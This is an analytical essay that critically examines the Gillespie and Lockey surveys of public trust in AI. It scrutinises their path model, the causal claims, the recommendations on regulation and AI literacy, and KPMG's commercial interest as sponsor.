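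The headline figures from the 2025 survey by Gillespie and colleagues combine all 47 countries. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 70% of people believe regulation is needed, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43% think current regulations are adequate. The 43% figure is probably too high for the original five countries, because the 2025 average includes many emerging economies. In 2022, 28% to 39% of people in the five countries were satisfied with existing safeguards, compared with 74% in China and 80% in India.

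## What the study says drives trust, and what it recommends

Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis based their advice partly on a path model, which is a set of linked regressions drawn as arrows between factors. The number on each arrow is an estimate of how strongly one factor predicts the next among people who are alike on the model's other factors. In this model, four factors predict trust in AI, and trust predicts acceptance of AI.

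### The model, arrow by arrow

The strongest predictor of trust is perceived safeguards, with a coefficient of .55. People also trust AI more if they expect it to create more jobs than it eliminates (.20) and if they are familiar with it (.12). They trust it slightly less if they think its effects on society are uncertain (−.08). Trust in turn predicts acceptance of AI (.47).

"Trust" here probably covers more than the willingness behind the 28% figure. In the 2020 Australian model, which has the same five main arrows, Lockey and colleagues combined willingness to trust AI with the belief that it is trustworthy. Their familiarity measure combined how well people felt they understood AI, whether they had used common applications, and whether they knew that those applications use AI. The technology test measured that knowledge poorly. Random error in a predictor tends to shrink its coefficient,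 so .12 may understate how much knowledge matters.

| Predictor | Effect on trust, Australia 2020 | Effect on trust, five countries | Effect on acceptance through trust, five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safeguards | .50 | .55 | .26 |
| AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | .17 | .20 | .09 |
| Familiarity with AI | .13 | .12 | .06 |
| AI's effects are uncertain | −.20 | −.08 | −.04 |

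The last column multiplies the two arrows along each route. For perceived safeguards, the sum is

.55 × .47 ≈ .26

This assumes that the coefficients are standardised, meaning that every factor is measured in standard deviations. Lockey and colleagues say their coefficients show relative importance, which makes sense only if they are standardised, but label them B, which often means unstandardised. If they are standardised, a person one standard deviation above average in perceived safeguards should be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in acceptance, through higher trust.

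The effect of perceived safeguards, .26, is smaller than "strongest driver" suggests. In the Australian survey, 28% of people tolerated AI, 42% accepted it, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it, which leaves about 7% who rejected it. Scoring those answers from 1 to 5 gives a standard deviation of about one step. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived safeguards therefore goes with about a quarter of a step, such as a quarter of the way from "tolerate" to "accept". Moving someone a full step this way would take a rise of about four standard deviations, roughly the distance from the most sceptical few per cent of people to the most satisfied few per cent.

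The last column may be incomplete for jobs, familiarity and uncertainty. In the Australian model, these three factors predicted acceptance both directly and through trust, while perceived safeguards predicted it only through trust.

Uncertainty was the second strongest predictor of trust in Australia but the weakest across the five countries. The ranking of the weaker predictors therefore depends on the sample or the questionnaire, and only the finding that perceived safeguards rank first looks reliable.

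### Whether the arrows show causes

In a path model, researchers choose which way each arrow points and use the data only to estimate the strength of each link. For a single pair of standardised measures, the coefficient is the same whichever one they treat as the cause.

Trust in AI could plausibly lead people to say that current rules are sufficient, rather than the reverse, because someone who already trusts AI has little reason to think the law needs changing. Most respondents probably knew little about the law on AI, which makes it more likely that they judged it by their general feeling about the technology.

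Such a general feeling could also produce the link by itself. All the answers came from one questionnaire, completed in one sitting. If a person's overall attitude to AI correlated at .74 with both perceived safeguards and trust, the two would correlate at about .55 (.74 × .74) even if neither affected the other. A correlation of .74 is high, so overall attitude probably isn't the whole explanation, but even a weaker influence could account for a good part of the coefficient. A habit of agreeing with statements would raise the coefficient further.

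The two measures also overlap in content. One of the safeguard statements was "the current law helps me feel that the use of AI is safe". People who don't feel that AI is safe are unlikely to agree with it, whatever they think of the law, and feeling that AI is safe is close to what most people mean by trusting it. Other statements, such as one on whether current rules are sufficient to control AI, overlap less with trust. Running the model with only those statements would show how much of the .55 comes from the overlap.

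The model also leaves out how much people expect to benefit from AI, which theories of technology adoption usually treat as a major factor. People who expect AI to be useful may also be more relaxed about how it is regulated. If so, part of the apparent effect of perceived safeguards on trust is due to expected benefits.

One path in the Australian model is based on an experiment. Lockey and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer questions about either AI in general or one of four specific uses. People trusted AI in general slightly more than the specific uses, with a coefficient of .03. This is the best causal evidence in the model because of the random assignment. It is also the smallest coefficient, although averaging the specific uses hides the difference between medical and hiring AI.

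In the researchers' favour, perceived safeguards were the strongest predictor of trust both in the Australian model and when the team repeated the analysis for these five countries with new respondents in 2022. The Australian model is only partly independent support, because its sample overlaps with the original five-country one. The 2022 result is stronger evidence, and together they make it very unlikely that the link is a fluke. They don't establish its direction, though, because a shared attitude or overlapping questions would produce the same result in every survey of this design.

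Lockey and colleagues nonetheless write as if the direction of causation were settled when they say that trust "leads to" acceptance. Journalists did the same with the 17-country report. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* said that low trust among Australians was "driven largely by" a perceived lack of safeguards. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing existing AI and privacy law to a randomly chosen half of a sample and then asking everyone how much they trust AI.

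### Trust rose without better safeguards

Between 2020 and 2022, trust in AI rose in the five countries, but perceived safeguards, which the researchers consider the main driver of trust, did not. This is harder for them to explain than any of the statistical objections.

Growing awareness of AI, the obvious alternative explanation, would account for little of the rise in trust under the model. Familiarity has a coefficient of .12, so an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity would raise trust by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Either familiarity matters more than this coefficient implies, or most of the rise came from something outside the model, such as expected benefits or good experiences with AI during the pandemic.

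The trend shows that trust can rise without people thinking the law has improved, but not that perceived safeguards have no effect. Trust might have risen further if people had felt better protected. A factor can also explain why one person trusts AI more than another without explaining why everyone's trust changes over time. Similarly, genes explain much of the difference in height between individuals, while better nutrition explains most of the rise in average height over the past century.

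### Uphold the principles of trustworthy AI

One of the study's three main recommendations is that organisations should follow eight principles when they build and use AI. Lockey and colleagues had already asked Australians about seven of them. An AI system should give accurate results, keep personal data safe, treat people fairly and work in a way that users can understand. The organisation behind it should look for possible harms and limit them, keep people in control of the system, and answer for what it does.

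The eighth is AI literacy, or helping people understand the systems they deal with, which 97% of Australians had called important for their trust.

Across the five countries, 95% of people rated the principles as at least moderately important. The share who gave them high importance ranged from 70% in the United States to 94% in Australia, though the Australian figure is not fully comparable. In its news release, the University of Queensland (2021) described the 95% as people who "expected organisations to uphold ethical principles of AI", which is a stronger claim than a rating of moderate importance supports.

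Near-unanimous answers like these are not very informative, because people have no reason to call accuracy or privacy unimportant when they don't have to give anything up to get them. In practice the principles can conflict, for example when a more accurate system is harder to explain or when testing for fairness requires collecting data on ethnicity. Asking people to choose between the principles would have given organisations more guidance.

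The principles also came from the researchers rather than the respondents. Lockey and colleagues say that the principles reflect those in government reports on ethical AI, including the European Commission's 2019 guidelines and Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and that the survey provides "clear public endorsement for them". The survey does show that the public has no objection to the experts' list, but not that following it would raise trust, since the path model doesn't include the principles.

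The best evidence for this recommendation is a finding elsewhere in the study that more people thought AI was capable than thought organisations built and ran it with integrity. If doubts about integrity hold trust back, better conduct on privacy, fairness and accountability is a sensible response.

Lockey and colleagues also advise organisations to adopt independent ethics reviews and to work with universities. They recommend regular reviews, both in-house and by outsiders, so that organisations keep checking a system after its launch. They favour reviews because people predicted that reviews would make them more willing to use AI, and universities because people have high confidence in them. Defence forces scored almost as well, and the Australian report names them alongside universities as suitable partners for business and government. But confidence ratings are weak evidence of who would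 make AI better. A hospital that bought diagnostic software would presumably gain more from a university's medical researchers than from the army.

### Strengthen regulation

The recommendation to strengthen regulation rests on the large coefficient for perceived safeguards and on the majorities who want AI regulated. Those majorities are enough to justify it as a response to public demand. The claim that stronger regulation would also raise trust assumes that perceived safeguards increase trust. It also assumes that stronger laws would change people's beliefs about the law, since those beliefs are what the model measures.

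A government could improve the public's perception of safeguards by passing a better law, explaining the laws it already has, or exaggerating how well they work. The model does not distinguish between these approaches. Lockey and colleagues recommend the first and call for regulation that is "fit-for-purpose", but they did not ask respondents which rules would meet that standard.

Governments may have noticed the series. The Australian Government's January 2024 interim response to its consultation on safe and responsible AI said that only a third of Australians thought the country had adequate guardrails for AI. This matches the 35% from the 2022 survey, so any influence here would be that of the later report. Academic papers cite the 2021 study, sometimes as evidence that trust is crucial to the acceptance of AI, which again treats the link between the two as causal.

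As of December 2026, Germany is the only one of the five countries with a comprehensive AI law, because the European Union's AI Act applies there. Some of the Act's bans are already in force, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, do not apply until December 2027. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, although some states have passed their own. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia still rely mainly on privacy, consumer and other existing laws.

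These differences offer a better test of the recommendation than the 2021 data. If stronger regulation raises trust, perceived safeguards and trust should rise more in Germany after 2027 than in the other four countries. If trust is really linked only to people's general attitude, the new duties should make little difference.

### Improve public knowledge of AI

Of the study's recommendations, improving public knowledge of AI has the weakest support as a way to raise trust. The coefficient for familiarity with AI was about a fifth of the one for perceived safeguards, and university education had no significant effect on trust or acceptance in the Australian model.

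The University of Queensland's news release reports Gillespie as saying that distrust "came from low awareness and understanding" of when and how organisations use AI. The study found distrust as well as low awareness and understanding, but in its model, awareness explains only a small part of trust. Some of that link may come from trust increasing familiarity, because the familiarity measure includes having used AI, and people are more likely to use what they trust.

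Finland complicates this advice. Lockey and colleagues cited Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki, as an example of the public education they wanted for Australia. But the 17-country report that followed in 2023 found that Finns were well informed about AI and had little trust in it. This doesn't mean the course lowered trust, and Finns might have trusted AI even less without it, but a well-informed public can evidently remain sceptical.

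In the 2025 survey, by contrast, 64% of people in emerging economies reported high AI literacy, compared with 46% in advanced economies, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Half of people in emerging economies had some AI training and three in five trusted AI, compared with 32% and two in five in advanced economies.

But those countries also differ in many other ways. More people there reported benefits from AI (82%, compared with 65%), and Gillespie attributed their higher trust to the greater benefits and opportunities that AI offers them. The literacy figures are also self-reported, so they may partly measure confidence. *Trust in AI* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) links low trust across the 17 countries to shared concerns about risk, even though most people expected benefits. Teaching people about AI could reduce mistaken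 concerns, but it could also increase justified ones.

Lockey and colleagues give better reasons for AI education than raising trust. People who understand AI can protect their own data, take part in public decisions about AI and form sounder views on how to regulate it. These benefits would justify the recommendation even if education left trust unchanged or lowered it.

### More trust, or AI that deserves it

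This raises the broader objection that the aim should be AI that deserves trust, not simply more trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued similarly that the goal for public institutions should be trust in those that are trustworthy.

Suppose one diagnostic system is right 95% of the time and another 60% of the time. A campaign that raises patients' willingness to rely on both by the same amount will help those who get the first system and harm those who get the second. A survey that measures only willingness to trust would make the campaign look like a success. Similarly, the finding that only 23% were willing to trust hiring AI is not a problem in itself, because it may be a fair judgement of the systems on sale in 2020.

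Most of what the researchers recommend, including independent reviews, privacy protection, human oversight and stronger laws, would make AI better as well as more trusted. Lockey and colleagues also write that people will be slow to adopt AI systems that do not prove trustworthy, and they list cases of biased and unlawful AI as legitimate causes of concern.

The reply applies better to the study's advice than to its framing of the results. The Australian report warns that public ambivalence will "impair societal uptake" of AI if nobody addresses it, which assumes that more uptake is good. The survey could not show whether trust was too low, because it measured people's opinions and not the quality of any system. That would take a study of whether people trust good systems more than bad ones.

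### KPMG's interest in the advice

KPMG has a business interest in these recommendations. In 2019, the firm launched AI in Control, a service that helps clients check their AI systems for qualities such as fairness and explainability. Companies that follow the advice to adopt reviews, certificates and codes of conduct are potential customers, as are those that need help with new regulation. Two of the five KPMG advisers on the Australian survey worked in related fields. Ali Akbari led the Australian firm's AI capability, and Richard Boele led its global business and human rights services.

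KPMG has also promoted the policy advice publicly. James Mabbott, the partner who leads its Futures group and another of the advisers, told iTnews in 2023 that many Australians wanted an independent AI regulator.

The main defence is that the university researchers, not KPMG, led the design and analysis, and Gillespie and colleagues say they carried out the 2025 survey independently. The separation was not complete, because Akbari is also named as an author on the 2023 report.

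There is no sign that KPMG's interest as sponsor distorted the answers. Some results were unwelcome to the firm. Commercial organisations, which include its clients, ranked near the bottom for public confidence, and most Australians thought these organisations used AI for financial gain. Zhang and Dafoe's American survey, which KPMG did not fund, found a similar preference for universities over companies.

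KPMG more likely influenced which solutions the survey covered. Respondents rated ethics reviews, certificates, standards and codes, all of which create work for firms that check and advise on AI. A survey with another sponsor might also have asked about a right to refuse AI decisions, compensation for people whom AI harms, or bans on some uses. Because the survey left these out, it can show that people like independent checks, but not that they prefer them to the alternatives.
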